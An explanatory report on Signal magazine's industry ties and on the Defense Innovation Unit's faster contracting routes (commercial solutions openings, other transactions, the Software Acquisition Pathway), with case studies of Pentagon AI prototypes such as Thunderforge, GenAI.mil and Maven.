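# Signal Magazine on the Defense Innovation Unit and the Reform of Military AI Buying

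## Signal, its publisher and the Defense Innovation Unit

Signal is a monthly American magazine about military communications, computing and intelligence. Its publisher is AFCEA International, the Armed Forces Communications and Electronics Association, a membership body for the armed forces, government departments and the companies that sell to them. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) is a Pentagon organisation set up in 2015 to get commercial technology into military use quickly. Both deal with a question that has occupied American defence officials for years, which is why commercially available software and artificial intelligence take so long to reach the armed forces. A common answer is that the technology is ready but the Department of Defense buys it too slowly. (The department has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, though only Congress can change its legal name.)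 People who hold this view tend to favour quicker kinds of contract, which the Pentagon has preferred for software since a memo of March 2025.

It matters who gives that answer, because a good many of the people giving it have something to sell.

### AFCEA and its money

Military and industry leaders founded AFCEA in 1946 to maintain the working contacts they had made during the Second World War, according to its *Eighty Years of Connection, Innovation and Mission* (2026). Signal began the same year and at first covered the Army Signal Corps, the branch that runs the Army's communications. AFCEA now has more than 30,000 individual and 1,700 corporate members in about 140 chapters worldwide (AFCEA, 2026).

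Individual membership in AFCEA costs $75 a year, or $50 for serving military and government staff, and includes the magazine, according to AFCEA's *Individual Rates*. AFCEA's *SIGNAL Media Information* lists annual subscriptions for non-members at $40 for the digital edition and $59 for print. A company that joins can name a number of its employees as "corporate associates", who get the same rights and free subscription as individual members. AFCEA said in an older, undated description that these companies often sponsor its conferences and make up a large portion of the exhibitors.

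The tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Armed Forces Communications And Electronics Association* show revenue of $26.1 million for the year to September 2024, including $23.7 million, or 90.8%, from "program services". Cause IQ's *Program areas at AFCEA* lists the association's programs as publications, about 15 events a year, and membership. The filing totals don't separate the three, but conferences probably bring in the largest share. If all 30,000 members paid the full $75, individual dues would come to about $2.25 million, less than a tenth of program income. Program income also fell from $17.4 million in the 2019 financial year to $10.4 million in 2021, when the pandemic had shut down AFCEA's usual conferences, then rose to $21.1 million in 2022. The amounts from corporate dues and advertising are harder to estimate.

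Companies seem to pay most of the cost of those conferences, since government and military staff pay no registration fee. Military and government staff made up 44% of the 10,449 people at WEST 2025, a naval conference in San Diego that AFCEA runs with the U.S. Naval Institute, but only 22% of those at TechNet Cyber, a Baltimore conference on cyber operations. AFCEA openly offers its corporate members access to these people. The benefits listed in its 2026 brochure include "brand exposure to key government buyers and decision-makers".

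### What Signal prints, and who pays for it

AFCEA's *2026 Media Planner* (2026), the association's price list for advertisers, gives Signal's average circulation in the 2025 financial year as 33,500, print and digital combined. It also includes results from a 2020 reader survey, in which nearly two-thirds of readers took part in buying decisions and about a fifth were evaluating or buying AI products. Among readers working in industry, 34% had retired from the military or government and now did similar work for a private employer. The survey is six years old and AFCEA uses it to sell advertising, so the exact numbers deserve some caution, but it is believable that the readership consists of buyers, sellers and a fair number of people who have been both.

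AFCEA's *About SIGNAL* describes a small in-house team of writers and editors in Fairfax, Virginia. The editor in chief, Nuray Taylor, also covers Navy and Marine Corps technology, according to AFCEA. The magazine's most straightforward content is personnel news. A typical short item, AFCEA's *Michael Confirmed as DOD's Undersecretary of Defense for Research and Engineering*, reports in a single sentence that Emil Michael had won confirmation to that post and would be the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Readers can check such reports against the public record, and the publisher's interests have little bearing on them.

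Interviews with officials and reports from conferences need more care. In June 2026 Kimberly Underwood of Signal recorded a podcast interview with Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, during TechNet Cyber. AFCEA both hosted the event and published the interview, and some of the exhibitors presumably hoped to sell to the Pentagon. Such interviews are a useful record of what a senior official intends, but they are much weaker evidence that a programme works, because officials in these settings are usually describing their own programmes.

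Outside authors write another part of the magazine. In AFCEA's *SIGNAL Writers Guide*, the editors ask mainly for articles by programme managers, technical experts and others who work on the project, and prefer not to receive pieces from public affairs departments. Such authors know the subject but also, almost by definition, have a stake in it. AFCEA's *Disclaimers* says in one sentence, covering all such pieces, that the opinions are the authors' own and do not necessarily reflect the positions of Signal or AFCEA. The author's biographical note tells a reader more, because the editors ask each contributor to include a current position and employer.

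Companies can also buy content. AFCEA writes in *Sponsored Content* that such material, when it succeeds, "increases or creates demand for a product or service". For $16,500 a company gets a two-page magazine feature on a topic it chooses, by a professional writer who interviews its experts. For $6,825 a Signal journalist interviews its executives on video for 20 minutes, and a summary article goes on the Signal website. AFCEA can reject material, but the advertiser has final approval of any piece AFCEA accepts. So an interview by a Signal journalist is not necessarily news.

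None of this shows that any particular article is wrong. The arrangement is common among trade magazines, and AFCEA describes its reporting as accurate, unbiased and ethical. However, nearly everyone who writes for Signal or talks to it has a reason to call the system slow, because when the Pentagon buys faster, vendors get paid sooner and programme managers get their tools sooner. They may well be right, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people with nothing to gain. A claim about delay needs support from someone like an auditor or a tester before it can be given much weight.

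AFCEA's *Working Toward More Agile Defense Acquisition* is an undated, one-paragraph notice for a "SIGNAL Executive Video". It compares defence buying to the weather: "Everyone complains about it, but no one does anything about it." It then calls this perception wrong, because many people in government and industry are working on improvements that will speed innovation to the "warfighter". The notice takes for granted that delay is the problem, and it doesn't discuss whether the innovations work. It names no speaker or sponsor. Executive videos are a paid product in the 2026 planner, and an older AFCEA media kit lists them alongside its advertising products, so this one may well be advertising, although nothing on the page confirms or rules that out.

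One notice is too little evidence to characterise a monthly magazine with an eighty-year history, but the 2026 editorial calendar is consistent with it. One issue has the theme "Software Rapid Acquisition", and its description, which AFCEA publishes for advertisers, presents fast software development and buying as a priority across the defence community.

### The words of defence buying

Four terms come up constantly in this debate, and an invented purchase shows how they fit together.

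Suppose an Army brigade wants software that predicts which of its trucks will break down. The Army normally needs a **requirement**, a formally approved statement of a military need, before it can spend heavily on such software. Even without one, it can pay a company for a **prototype**, a trial version to test whether the idea works. In this example, the company runs its software on forty trucks for six months. The predictions are good and the mechanics like the software.

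Now the Army wants the software on every truck it owns. To buy it, the Army needs a **program of record**, an approved purchase with its own line in the defence budget. But the Army drew up next year's budget before the trial ended, so there is no line for truck software. The trial money has run out, and the company has to pay its engineers for a year or more while its only military customer buys nothing. This gap between a successful prototype and a funded purchase is called the **valley of death**, and many suppliers fail in it. If the company survives until the Army gets a budget line, the software becomes a program of record and is funded more or less every year.

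If the software had raised false alarms on a third of the trucks, the Army would have let the trial lapse in the same way, and the company could still have sincerely blamed the valley of death. Outsiders would find the two cases hard to tell apart. Anyone who blames slow buying for the absence of military AI therefore has to show that the prototypes worked, not just count the ones that were never adopted.

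### The Defense Innovation Unit

Ash Carter, then defence secretary, launched the unit in August 2015 as Defense Innovation Unit Experimental, or DIUx, headquartered in Silicon Valley. It had a shaky start, so in May 2016 Carter announced a relaunch in which the unit would report directly to the secretary's office and open a second site in Boston. That year the unit published its first commercial solutions opening, a competitive call that states a problem and invites companies to propose commercial products. Its staff had developed the method with Army contracting officers. The unit also signed its first prototype agreement in 2016. "Experimental" was later dropped from the name to signal that the unit was permanent.

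DIU later lost its direct line to the secretary. Michael Brown, director from September 2018 to September 2022, ran it from a lower place in the hierarchy, and it regained the line only in April 2023, when Doug Beck, a vice president at Apple and a Navy reservist, took over. Rank matters because DIU can pay for a prototype, but one of the armed services usually has to fund anything bigger. Beck said he aimed to get products to the forces in quantity, after years in which DIU had proved it could run trials. To that end, he began placing DIU staff inside the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US forces in a region or a field of war.

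Beck resigned on 25 August 2025. Albon (2025) reported that day, in *Defense Innovation Unit head Doug Beck resigns*, that the reasons were not immediately clear and that a DIU spokesperson would not comment.

In January 2026 the Pentagon reorganised its innovation offices under its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, and announced Owen West as DIU's new director. West is a former Marine who was an assistant secretary of defence in the first Trump administration and had more recently worked inside the Pentagon on the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting drive. This time DIU kept its direct line to the defence secretary, at least formally. In *Travis Metz to lead DIU as Owen West takes 'leave of absence'* (Vincent, 2026), an unnamed official says the unit sits "in the same place" as before, with its head reporting straight to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth.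 How much day-to-day direction comes from Michael instead is difficult to judge from outside.

In an interview for DefenseScoop's *DIU's first active-duty military deputy wants to help U.S. forces*, West described two instructions from Hegseth. One was to stop the military spending more on its weapons than its enemies spend on the targets those weapons destroy. The other was to improve what West called the conversion ratio, the amount of equipment that reaches the field for each contract dollar. DIU also got its first full-time military deputy, Major General Joseph Kunkel of the Air Force, to bring it closer to the services. Kunkel said he spent six hours reviewing DIU's projects with Space Force staff and found some that the Space Force did not want. A prototype with no willing customer is headed for the valley of death, however quickly DIU awarded the contract.

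In the same interview, West said that the new defence technology firms cost far less than the large established contractors but are "still behind" in capability, an admission that West's job gave strong reason to avoid. West added that some of their products need to mature, and expected this to happen quickly. The remark was about defence technology in general rather than AI specifically, but it is still hard to reconcile with the idea that the technology is ready and only the buying is slow.

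By July 2026 West was cutting DIU's seven technology priorities to three. The seven were AI, autonomy, space, human systems, emerging technologies, cyber and energy, according to *New DIU Director Owen West Leading Agency's Tech Priority Realignment* (Bennet, 2026). The new three are drones, autonomous warfare and "kill webs", networks that connect sensors to weapons. All three can use a great deal of AI, so the change does not necessarily mean less AI. But AI no longer has its own portfolio at DIU, and software for uses such as office work or logistics fits less clearly into the agency's priorities than it did a year earlier.

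West led DIU only briefly. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command, and on 2 October Vincent reported that West was taking a "leave of absence" from DIU to run the Pentagon's portfolio for unmanned systems and help set up the command. West had not formally given up the post, so West's deputy, Travis Metz, became acting director. Metz had spent 25 years in venture capital and private equity, founded an AI consulting firm, and led the Pentagon's billion-dollar Drone Dominance Program. By 2 December West was appearing in public as chief executive of Project Agincourt, the effort to build the new command, as shown in a photograph accompanying *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

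The unit has kept starting prototypes through all this. For Project Hydra, one of the newest, DIU and the Space Force have picked three companies to build trial systems for tactical command and control (DefenseScoop, *DIU, Space Force tap 3 companies for tactical C2 prototyping effort*, 4 December 2026).

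## How the faster buying routes work

DIU's standard procedure is to choose a company through a commercial solutions opening (CSO) and then sign an other transaction (OT) agreement with it. Officials often mention these two alongside the Software Acquisition Pathway (SWP), but only the OT is an agreement. A CSO is a way to choose a supplier, and the SWP is a way to run a software programme.

### Three tools in one purchase

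Suppose the Army puts the truck software on the SWP. The programme office writes a short statement of what the mechanics need, then keeps a list of features that it reorders as the mechanics try each release. To find a supplier, the office publishes the problem as a CSO. Twenty companies reply, and the office signs an OT with one of them for a trial. If the trial succeeds, the office can sign a production OT with the same company without holding another competition.

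A programme on the SWP must show that its software is viable and effective within a year of first committing money to develop it. After that, it must deliver new capability at least annually, according to the 2020 instruction quoted in DefenseScoop's *Hegseth issues edict on DOD software acquisition*. In *Software Acquisition*, the Defense Acquisition University, which trains the Pentagon's buyers, strongly discourages these programmes from fixing cost, schedule and performance targets at the start. Instead, managers assess at least once a year whether the software's value to its users justifies its cost. Leaving the targets open suits software because users often change their minds once they have tried something, but it also removes the usual way for outsiders to tell that a programme is late or over budget.

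The Software Acquisition Pathway (SWP) does nothing by itself to bring in commercial companies, a senior defence official admitted to DefenseScoop. The Commercial Solutions Opening (CSO) and the Other Transaction (OT) are meant to do that.

### DIU's procedure, from problem to production

DIU's power to sign OTs for prototypes comes from section 4022 of title 10, the U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*. "Prototype" is a broad term there and includes a pilot of commercial technology or a round of software development. The project must also meet at least one of four conditions:

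- A "nontraditional" defence contractor or non-profit research institution plays a significant part.
- All the significant participants are small businesses or nontraditional contractors.
- Sources outside the federal government pay at least a third of the cost.
- A senior procurement official finds in writing that exceptional circumstances justify an OT.

A nontraditional contractor is one that has gone at least a year without a defence contract subject to the government's full cost accounting rules. The definition has no size limit, so a very large commercial company can qualify.

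The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) updated its procedure in March 2026. Under its *Commercial Solutions Opening (CSO)* (2026), DIU first posts an "area of interest" on its website, a problem statement that it deliberately keeps broader than a normal government solicitation. The statement can be very short. Albon reports in *In the wake of Hegseth's software memo, experts eye further change* that Justin Fanelli, the Navy's chief technology officer, spoke of using three sentences in place of 3,000 pages of requirements.

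Companies answer with a solution brief of about five pages or fifteen slides, covering the technology, the company's finances and its plans for selling the product. DIU judges each brief without ranking it against the others and invites a few companies to pitch. At the pitch, a company gives a rough price, a schedule and any limits on the government's use of its intellectual property.

DIU regularly gets more promising ideas than it can fund, so even a good pitch may go unfunded. It can hold a pitch for 180 days while it looks for money. If it finds none, the company is no longer considered for that problem. Once DIU has funding for a pitch, the company writes a full proposal, with a work plan and a total price, and negotiates terms with the government. DIU normally doesn't pay for any of this preparation. An agreements officer, the only person who can commit the government, then signs the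 prototype OT. The trial should generally last no more than 24 months.

DIU often makes awards within 60 to 90 days, according to the Defense Innovation Unit's *Work With Us*. That is fast for defence buying, but it covers only the time before the trial begins, and the forces could still wait two years for a finished product. A senior official told DefenseScoop in March 2025 that DIU had awarded more than 500 OTs this way since 2016, about 88% of them to nontraditional vendors and 68% to small businesses. These figures show good access for such companies, but they don't show how many of the products worked.

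OTs have their biggest advantage in the last stage, production. The department can award a production contract or OT without a new competition if it chose the prototype's participants competitively and they completed the project successfully. The buyer can be a different organisation from the one that ran the trial, so the Army can buy a product that DIU tested.

Much therefore depends on how "successfully" is defined. Under Defense Innovation Unit rules, the programme manager and the agreements officer decide in writing whether a project succeeded. They can do so on any of three grounds: the project met its key technical goals, satisfied the measures in the agreement, or produced a "particularly favorable or unexpected result". The procedure does not require an independent test, so a prototype legally counts as successful if its own managers were satisfied with it. They may well be right,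 but this is a weaker standard than the word "successfully" suggests.

### The rules an OT avoids, and those it doesn't

OTs are exempt from much, but not all, of procurement law. The table combines the exemptions in *Other Transaction Authority (OTA)*, a guide by MITRE, a non-profit that advises the government, with the conditions in section 4022. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is Congress's auditor.

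| Rule | What it normally involves | Position of a prototype OT |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Acquisition Regulation | The general rulebook for government contracts | Exempt |
| Competition in Contracting Act | Full and open competition for most contracts | Exempt, though officials must compete awards "to the maximum extent practicable" |
| Cost Accounting Standards | Government-specific ways of recording costs | Exempt |
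| Truth in Negotiations Act | Certified cost data from suppliers on large contracts | Exempt |
| Bid protests | A loser's right to challenge an award | Outside the normal process; GAO has limited jurisdiction, but a loser can go to the Court of Federal Claims |
| Procurement Integrity Act | Ethics rules, including a ban on leaking bids | Applies |
| Audit access | GAO's right to examine records | Applies above $5 million, with exceptions |
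| High-level approval | Written justification for large awards | Applies above $100 million; above $500 million, Congress gets 30 days' notice |

GAO's right of access doesn't extend to a company that has signed no other agreement allowing a government audit in the previous year, so the newcomers that DIU most wants to attract are among the hardest suppliers to audit. The contracting office can also waive the right by notifying Congress and GAO.

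### Two kinds of CSO, and a change in the law

The Pentagon has two procedures called "commercial solutions opening". DIU designed its version to award prototype OTs. Congress later wrote a separate version into section 3458 of title 10, which the department can also use to award ordinary contracts. DAU recommends DIU's version because the section 3458 procedure brings back some standard rules and allows only fixed-price awards.

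Congress amended section 3458 in December 2025, and lawyers disagree about how much changed. Burkhart, McAdams and Beard (2026) write in *An Offeror's Legal Guide to Commercial Solutions Openings* that the government can now skip the prototype and award a production OT directly from a CSO, and that the product no longer has to be "innovative". Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes the amendment more modestly, as a wider power to award follow-on production without competition after a competitive first award.

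The modest reading seems to fit the wording better. The amended section of the U.S. Code, *Authority to acquire innovative commercial products and commercial services*, covers "follow-on" production of something the department has already acquired. It defines production OTs as section 4022 does, and that section is about moving a successfully completed prototype into production. It is hard to see how a first purchase with no prototype fits that definition. However, Burkhart and colleagues report that the Army listed production OTs among the possible awards in a February 2026 counter-drone CSO, so buyers may already be acting on the broader reading.

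### The March 2025 memo and Signal's report of it

These tools all predate Hegseth's Department of Defense memo, *Directing Modern Software Acquisition to Maximize Lethality* (2025). Hegseth made the SWP the preferred route for all software development in business and weapon programmes. For software on that route, he made CSOs and OTs the default wherever a project meets the legal conditions for them. He also barred the department's components from adding restrictions that the law doesn't require. He gave the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment 30 days to write an implementation plan in coordination with DIU's director. Officials told DefenseScoop that DIU and DAU would also train other buyers.

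Although the SWP was the default, DAU says programmes already delivering software could continue as they were and switch at a natural break, such as the end of a contract. Senior officials were to demand a justification from programmes that stayed off the SWP.

AFCEA's *DoD Reaffirms Software Acquisition Pathway Use*, a short news report in Signal, gets the memo's main points right (the preferred pathway, the new defaults and the 30-day plan) but almost certainly gets its date wrong. It gives February 6, but the signed copy is stamped March 6, 2025, and DefenseScoop and MITRE also give the March date. Steve Morani, then the Pentagon's acting acquisition chief, said the memo came six weeks into Hegseth's tenure, which fits March and not February.

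Signal also quoted the memo as saying that CSOs and OTs "are now the default", but that sentence isn't in the memo. Hegseth's sentence limits the order to projects that meet the legal conditions. Without that limit, a reader could conclude that the Pentagon may use an OT to buy any software it likes. Signal described DIU as a joint author of the plan, but DIU's role was to coordinate.

A major weapons programme can use the SWP for its software, and DAU answers that exact question with "Absolutely". Signal was therefore also wrong to write that the pathway was "not meant for major defense acquisition programs unless specified". Congress exempted software on the pathway from being treated as a major programme, which would involve extra procedure, unless a senior official directs otherwise.

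These errors don't change the general message, but anyone relying on the article for the rules would get some of them wrong. Signal wasn't the only publication to report the memo mostly in the Pentagon's own words.

About 82 programmes were using the SWP when Hegseth signed the memo, Albon reported, but few of the largest programmes were among them. In 2024, GAO looked at 53 software-heavy major weapons programmes, and only one reported using the SWP. That programme had since left it, GAO's Shelby Oakley said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Meeting the Software Challenge*.

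SIGNAL Media's *DOD Strives To Revolutionize Software Acquisition* is an interview with George Lamb, who directed cloud and software modernisation in the office of the Pentagon's chief information officer. Lamb expected use of the pathway to grow from "82 to 84 programs" to nearly all of them. Lamb called the pilots successful but offered no measurements, and conceded that there "haven't been huge successes" with older programmes. One example was the National Background Investigation Services, a system for vetting people who need security clearances, which joined the pathway early, ran into trouble and was retooling to try again. This is only one case, but it suggests that the right pathway is not enough to make a badly run project succeed.

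### Untrained staff, weak oversight and thin competition

Oakley's criticisms are especially credible because GAO neither sells software nor depends on getting it quickly. Some programme managers had told GAO that the SWP didn't apply to them, or that their contractor handled the software and they had no insight into it. Others said they lacked people with the necessary expertise. Oakley thought it "a little bit unrealistic" to expect staff to know how to work this way without more resources.

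OTs add to the difficulty because writing one is more like starting from scratch, Oakley said, while a conventional contract follows a formula. GAO had also raised concerns about whether the government could oversee OTs effectively and structure them to get what it wanted.

Major General Luke Cropsey, who ran the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, was much more enthusiastic. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the newer tools let the service deal directly with start-ups that would otherwise work as subcontractors to a large defence firm. His main example was a cloud-based air defence system, but the team there had used a contract from the small business research programme rather than an OT, so the example supports flexible contracting in general more than it supports OTs. Cropsey agreed with Oakley that contracting officers need a different skill set.

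The reformers' answer is training. An Air Force official told Albon that use of an app run by the Air Force's CSO training centre rose from about 200 people at a time to nearly 3,000 within weeks of the memo. Buyers clearly wanted help, but it will probably take years to find out whether they can now negotiate a good OT.

The worry about competition is that there may be none after the first award. In the truck example, the company might beat nineteen rivals for a $3 million trial and then get a $90 million production deal without competing again. A competitor whose software improved during the trial would have no right to bid on the production deal, which would fall below the $100 million level at which section 4022 requires a special justification.

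DAU replies that CSOs and OTs increase competition by lowering the barriers for companies new to defence. It also advises splitting work among several contractors, so that a programme can drop one that fails to deliver. Both points seem right, but having more companies compete at the start doesn't protect the government if it later needs one company's code to keep the trucks running.

OTs carry no standard rights to data or software, so each team has to negotiate them. Government money spent under an OT also does not count as public investment when officials determine data rights in later standard contracts. An untrained or inexperienced team could therefore pay for software and remain dependent on its supplier, which would limit competition. MITRE's *Acquiring Commercial Solutions* calls this dependence "vendor lock".

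Some supporters also wanted to speed up testing. Jason Brown of the software firm Applied Intuition told Albon that test and evaluation "needs to be completely reworked". An Atlantic Council commission suggested that more mature vendors might certify some of their own products. Existing tests may be badly suited to software, but self-certification would weaken one of the main checks on a hasty purchase.

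### The November 2025 memoranda

On 7 November 2025 Hegseth declared the Defense Acquisition System "dead" and announced a "Warfighting Acquisition System" to replace it (Swabb, Olsen and colleagues, 2025, *Defense Acquisition System Reforms*). The Department of War's *Secretary of War Announces Acquisition Reform* lists three memoranda, on acquisition, joint requirements and arms sales abroad, along with a new strategy.

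The acquisition memorandum extended the March approach well beyond software. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Secretary Hegseth Issues Directives to Transform Acquisition Process and Defense Industrial Base* (2025), new guidance would put commercial products first and make CSOs a preferred way to buy them. If nothing suitable existed, buyers would have to consider adapting a commercial product before developing a new one. New "portfolio acquisition executives" would each control a group of programmes and could make trade-offs among them. The requirements memorandum began to dismantle the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, the central process for approving joint requirements, and left each service to decide its own requirements.

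Hegseth also planned to address the lack of competition. The guidance was to call for several qualified suppliers and, where appropriate, for keeping two of them through to production. That would answer much of the objection to uncontested follow-on awards, though a programme may not have the money to pay two suppliers. Axios' *Defense industry heaps praise on Hegseth's weapons-buying reformation* (2025) reports that the plans also included bigger and longer contracts. These could tie the government more closely to whoever wins them.

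Industry was delighted, as the Axios headline suggests. In *Defense Business Briefing*, Liang (2025) expected the overhaul to raise questions about cost, competition and government leverage. Arms Control Today's *Pentagon, Congress Push Military Acquisition Changes* reports that the Pentagon had also begun using alternative buying methods for nuclear and strategic systems, including a sea-launched cruise missile, which raised the stakes.

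The Joint Acceleration Reserve may be the change most relevant to small AI suppliers. The requirements memorandum created this fund, starting with the 2027 budget cycle, for solutions to joint military problems. It is meant to help solutions that have passed the Pentagon's own experiments cross the "valley of death" between prototype and production.

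## AI prototypes and their commercial suppliers

In mid-2025 Signal interviewed Jonathan Elliott, acting director of the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell. Elliott's job was to find where generative AI would be useful to the armed forces. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the Pentagon's central office for data and AI, had launched the cell in December 2024 with DIU's help. MeriTalk reported that CDAO and DIU had about $100 million for this work across the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years.

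The partnership's founders had in mind the "valley of death" between prototype and production. Doug Beck, then DIU's director, said in GovCIO's *DOD Wants to Accelerate GenAI With AI Rapid Capabilities Cell* that the partnership would build in standards, policy and requirements "from the beginning" so that successful technology could spread faster.

### What the cell set out to learn

The cell planned four pilots covering 15 "use cases", according to SIGNAL Media's *Novel DoD Group Begins Prototype Production*. Crews would start building the prototypes that month, about half a year after the launch, and the cell's leaders wanted to deliver them within the year. Signal named no supplier and quoted only Elliott, who could not discuss individual use cases because of classification rules.

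The 15 use cases are presumably the eight military and seven administrative areas listed in CDAO's *AI Rapid Capabilities Cell*. They include weapons testing, cyber operations, human resources and health records. Task Force Lima, an earlier Pentagon group on generative AI, had identified them. These areas are broad, so the figure of 15 is less precise than it sounds, and four pilots could only sample them.

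Elliott wanted to learn from the prototypes whether each tool solved the problem the cell had built it for, and whether it had improved its users' performance "or maybe decreased" it. If a logistics prototype worked, for example, the cell could recommend generative AI for logistics across the department. Elliott also wanted to learn how much computing power the department needs, where and how it should buy it, and what the cost models are.

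The cell would test throughout development instead of holding one large test at the end. Developers would use the results of each round to decide what to change for the next. This makes sense for software, especially software whose faults may show up only in use. But Elliott described only tests that help a team improve its own product, not independent tests of whether the department should buy it.

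The interview casts some doubt on the view that the technology is ready and only the buying is slow, because Elliott, the official in charge, did not yet know in mid-2025 which uses were worth buying. Elliott was enthusiastic about generative AI, calling it a "groundbreaking solution for a lot of things", and had told a conference that June that chatbots were already bringing "massive productivity gains". But Elliott also told Signal that it would not suit every kind of work, and that the cell still had to find out where it helped, hindered or made no difference.

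Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the Pentagon's CDAO awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million in June 2025, then awarded Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each in July. The companies will receive the full amounts only if CDAO takes up all its options. Still, the department had contracts with four of the leading AI companies at around the time the cell's crews were starting to build. This makes it hard to argue that slow contracting was the obstacle, at least to getting access to general-purpose models.

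### What became of the cell

Elliott had also promised Signal a general tool that any employee could query in daily work, and the department quickly delivered one. GenAI.mil, a website launched in December 2025, gives staff access to commercial AI models. CDAO's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025) credits the cell with driving the project. The first model available was Google's Gemini for Government, cleared for sensitive but unclassified information. The department added Grok and ChatGPT on 31 August 2026, according to Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (2026).

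CDAO lists among its 2026 milestones that GenAI.mil reached a million unique users and nearly 40 million prompts, or about 40 prompts per user. By September, a senior official was claiming more than two million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

These figures show that the department can get software to its staff very quickly when it wants to. They are weaker evidence that the software is useful, partly because the Pentagon has mandated the use of GenAI.mil (Collins, 2026, *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation*). By July 2026 a separate task force was placing technical experts in units such as the 82nd Airborne Division to help those units fit the tools into their work, which suggests that access alone was not enough.

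The four pilots are much harder to trace, and no results seem to be public. CDAO's web page still described the cell as active in July 2026. GovConWire's *How DOW's AI Rapid Capabilities Cell Is Accelerating GenAI for Military Missions* (2026), a March profile promoting a conference where Elliott was due to speak, called Elliott the cell's director. But it relied on Elliott's remarks from the previous June and gave no findings. The pilots may have gone well and stayed classified, or the cell may have learned that some of the uses weren't worth pursuing. Either outcome would be useful to know, since the pilots were meant to guide larger purchases.

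In August 2025, after the interview, the deputy defence secretary moved CDAO under the Pentagon's research and engineering chief. The office had previously reported directly to the deputy secretary, and some analysts warned that the move could bury its work. But Andrew Mapes, CDAO's acting deputy, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the office could now move faster and concentrate on delivery.

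On 13 November 2026, the department renamed CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, after President Trump ordered federal agencies in September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their official language. The new name marks no technical advance, as Vincent (2026) points out in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, and existing programmes continue. Cameron Stanley, who runs the office, said "We have moved beyond experimental prototypes", according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). That may be true of GenAI.mil and of Maven, a targeting and command system made by Palantir, but it overstates the progress of some other projects.

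### Scale AI and Thunderforge

Thunderforge is DIU's project to bring AI into military planning. Planners at a large headquarters read many reports, develop several courses of action, compare them, and write long plans and orders, often under time pressure. DIU wanted software that could summarise the reports, draft the plans, and run automated wargames to compare the options.

DIU advertised the problem in 2024 through a commercial solutions opening. DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* (2025) reports that DIU awarded a prototype contract to Scale AI in March 2025. Scale AI supplies AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own. Microsoft contributes language models, and the defence technology company Anduril contributes Lattice, its platform for combining data from drones and other sensors. Defense One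 (2025) noted that DIU did not disclose the contract's value. The first users were Indo-Pacific Command and European Command, and DIU planned to extend the system to the other combatant commands if it met expectations.

By October 2026 both commands were using Thunderforge, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an item from Breaking Defense. In an independent test, planning teams using the tool reportedly completed "mission analysis" 36% faster, with work at least as good as that of control groups. If the result holds up, it is the kind of evidence Elliott's cell was looking for, because the test compared the teams with people doing the same job without the tool and checked quality as well as speed.

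The result warrants caution, though, because the summary identifies the tester only as "a leading defense research organization" and doesn't give the number of teams. The result also appeared alongside a new Scale AI e-book for senior military planners. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page for that e-book, overstates the result. It advertises a 36% cut in "strategic and operational planning time", but the reported test covered mission analysis, an early step in which staff work out what a mission requires, so planning as a whole wouldn't necessarily be 36% faster.

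Some of Thunderforge's more ambitious features may also not have been built yet. In an undated article on what it calls agentic warfare, Scale AI wrote that agents "will be designed" to run thousands of simulations overnight.

No follow-on production award for Thunderforge seems to have been announced. DIU's current guideline allows 24 months for a trial, which gives Thunderforge until about March 2027, so the lack of an award is not yet a sign of trouble. Scale AI also differs from the companies typically caught in the "valley of death" between prototype and production, because it already had a $250 million purchasing agreement with the government from 2022, according to the Mack Institute, a research centre at the Wharton business school.

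### Anduril and the Army

Anduril, a junior partner in Thunderforge, leads its own team in the Army's Next Generation Command and Control project. The Army wants to put a division's data on one common layer so that soldiers and companies can add apps and devices without building a separate system for each.

The Army set up two parallel prototypes. A team led by Anduril has been working with the 4th Infantry Division, and one led by Lockheed Martin, a large established contractor, with the 25th. The Army says it used ten months of feedback from both divisions to design the common data layer. This arrangement eases some of the worry about limited competition, because the Army can compare two working systems before it commits, and the soldiers who will use them have a say.

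In May 2026 the 4th Infantry Division tested its version of the system in Ivy Mass, an exercise across two large training areas in Colorado. According to the Army, the exercise "stressed every element" of the system at division scale. That is a much more demanding test than an office demonstration. However, the Army is describing its own project, and a demanding test does not by itself show that the system performed well.

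Anduril's position doesn't depend on this one prototype. In March 2026 it won a contract vehicle reported to be worth up to $20 billion. A contract vehicle is an umbrella agreement that sets the terms and a maximum value, and buyers place separate orders under it. Actual orders may total far less than the maximum.

In *A turning point at the Pentagon*, Mathews (2026) treats the deal as a sign that the department is moving beyond "limited pilot projects" with start-ups. That seems fair for Anduril, but one very large agreement is weak evidence about the prospects of a small company with a good prototype and no budget line. The deal could even hurt such a company if buyers find it easier to place another order with Anduril than to hold a competition.

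### Palantir, Maven and the war with Iran

Palantir's Maven Smart System is the most established of these products. It combines intelligence from many sources, shows commanders what is happening on the battlefield, and helps them find and choose targets. The Mack Institute puts the Maven contract at $480 million over five years. In 2026 Pentagon leaders directed that Maven become a program of record, and Vincent reports that investment in it has risen sharply across the armed forces.

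The best-known claim for Maven is that, with it, about 20 people in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps did targeting work that had taken some 2,000 in 2003. The figures come from *Beyond Targeting*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026). The hundredfold difference is striking even allowing for other changes since 2003, such as better sensors and networks. But it doesn't show whether the smaller team chooses the right targets.

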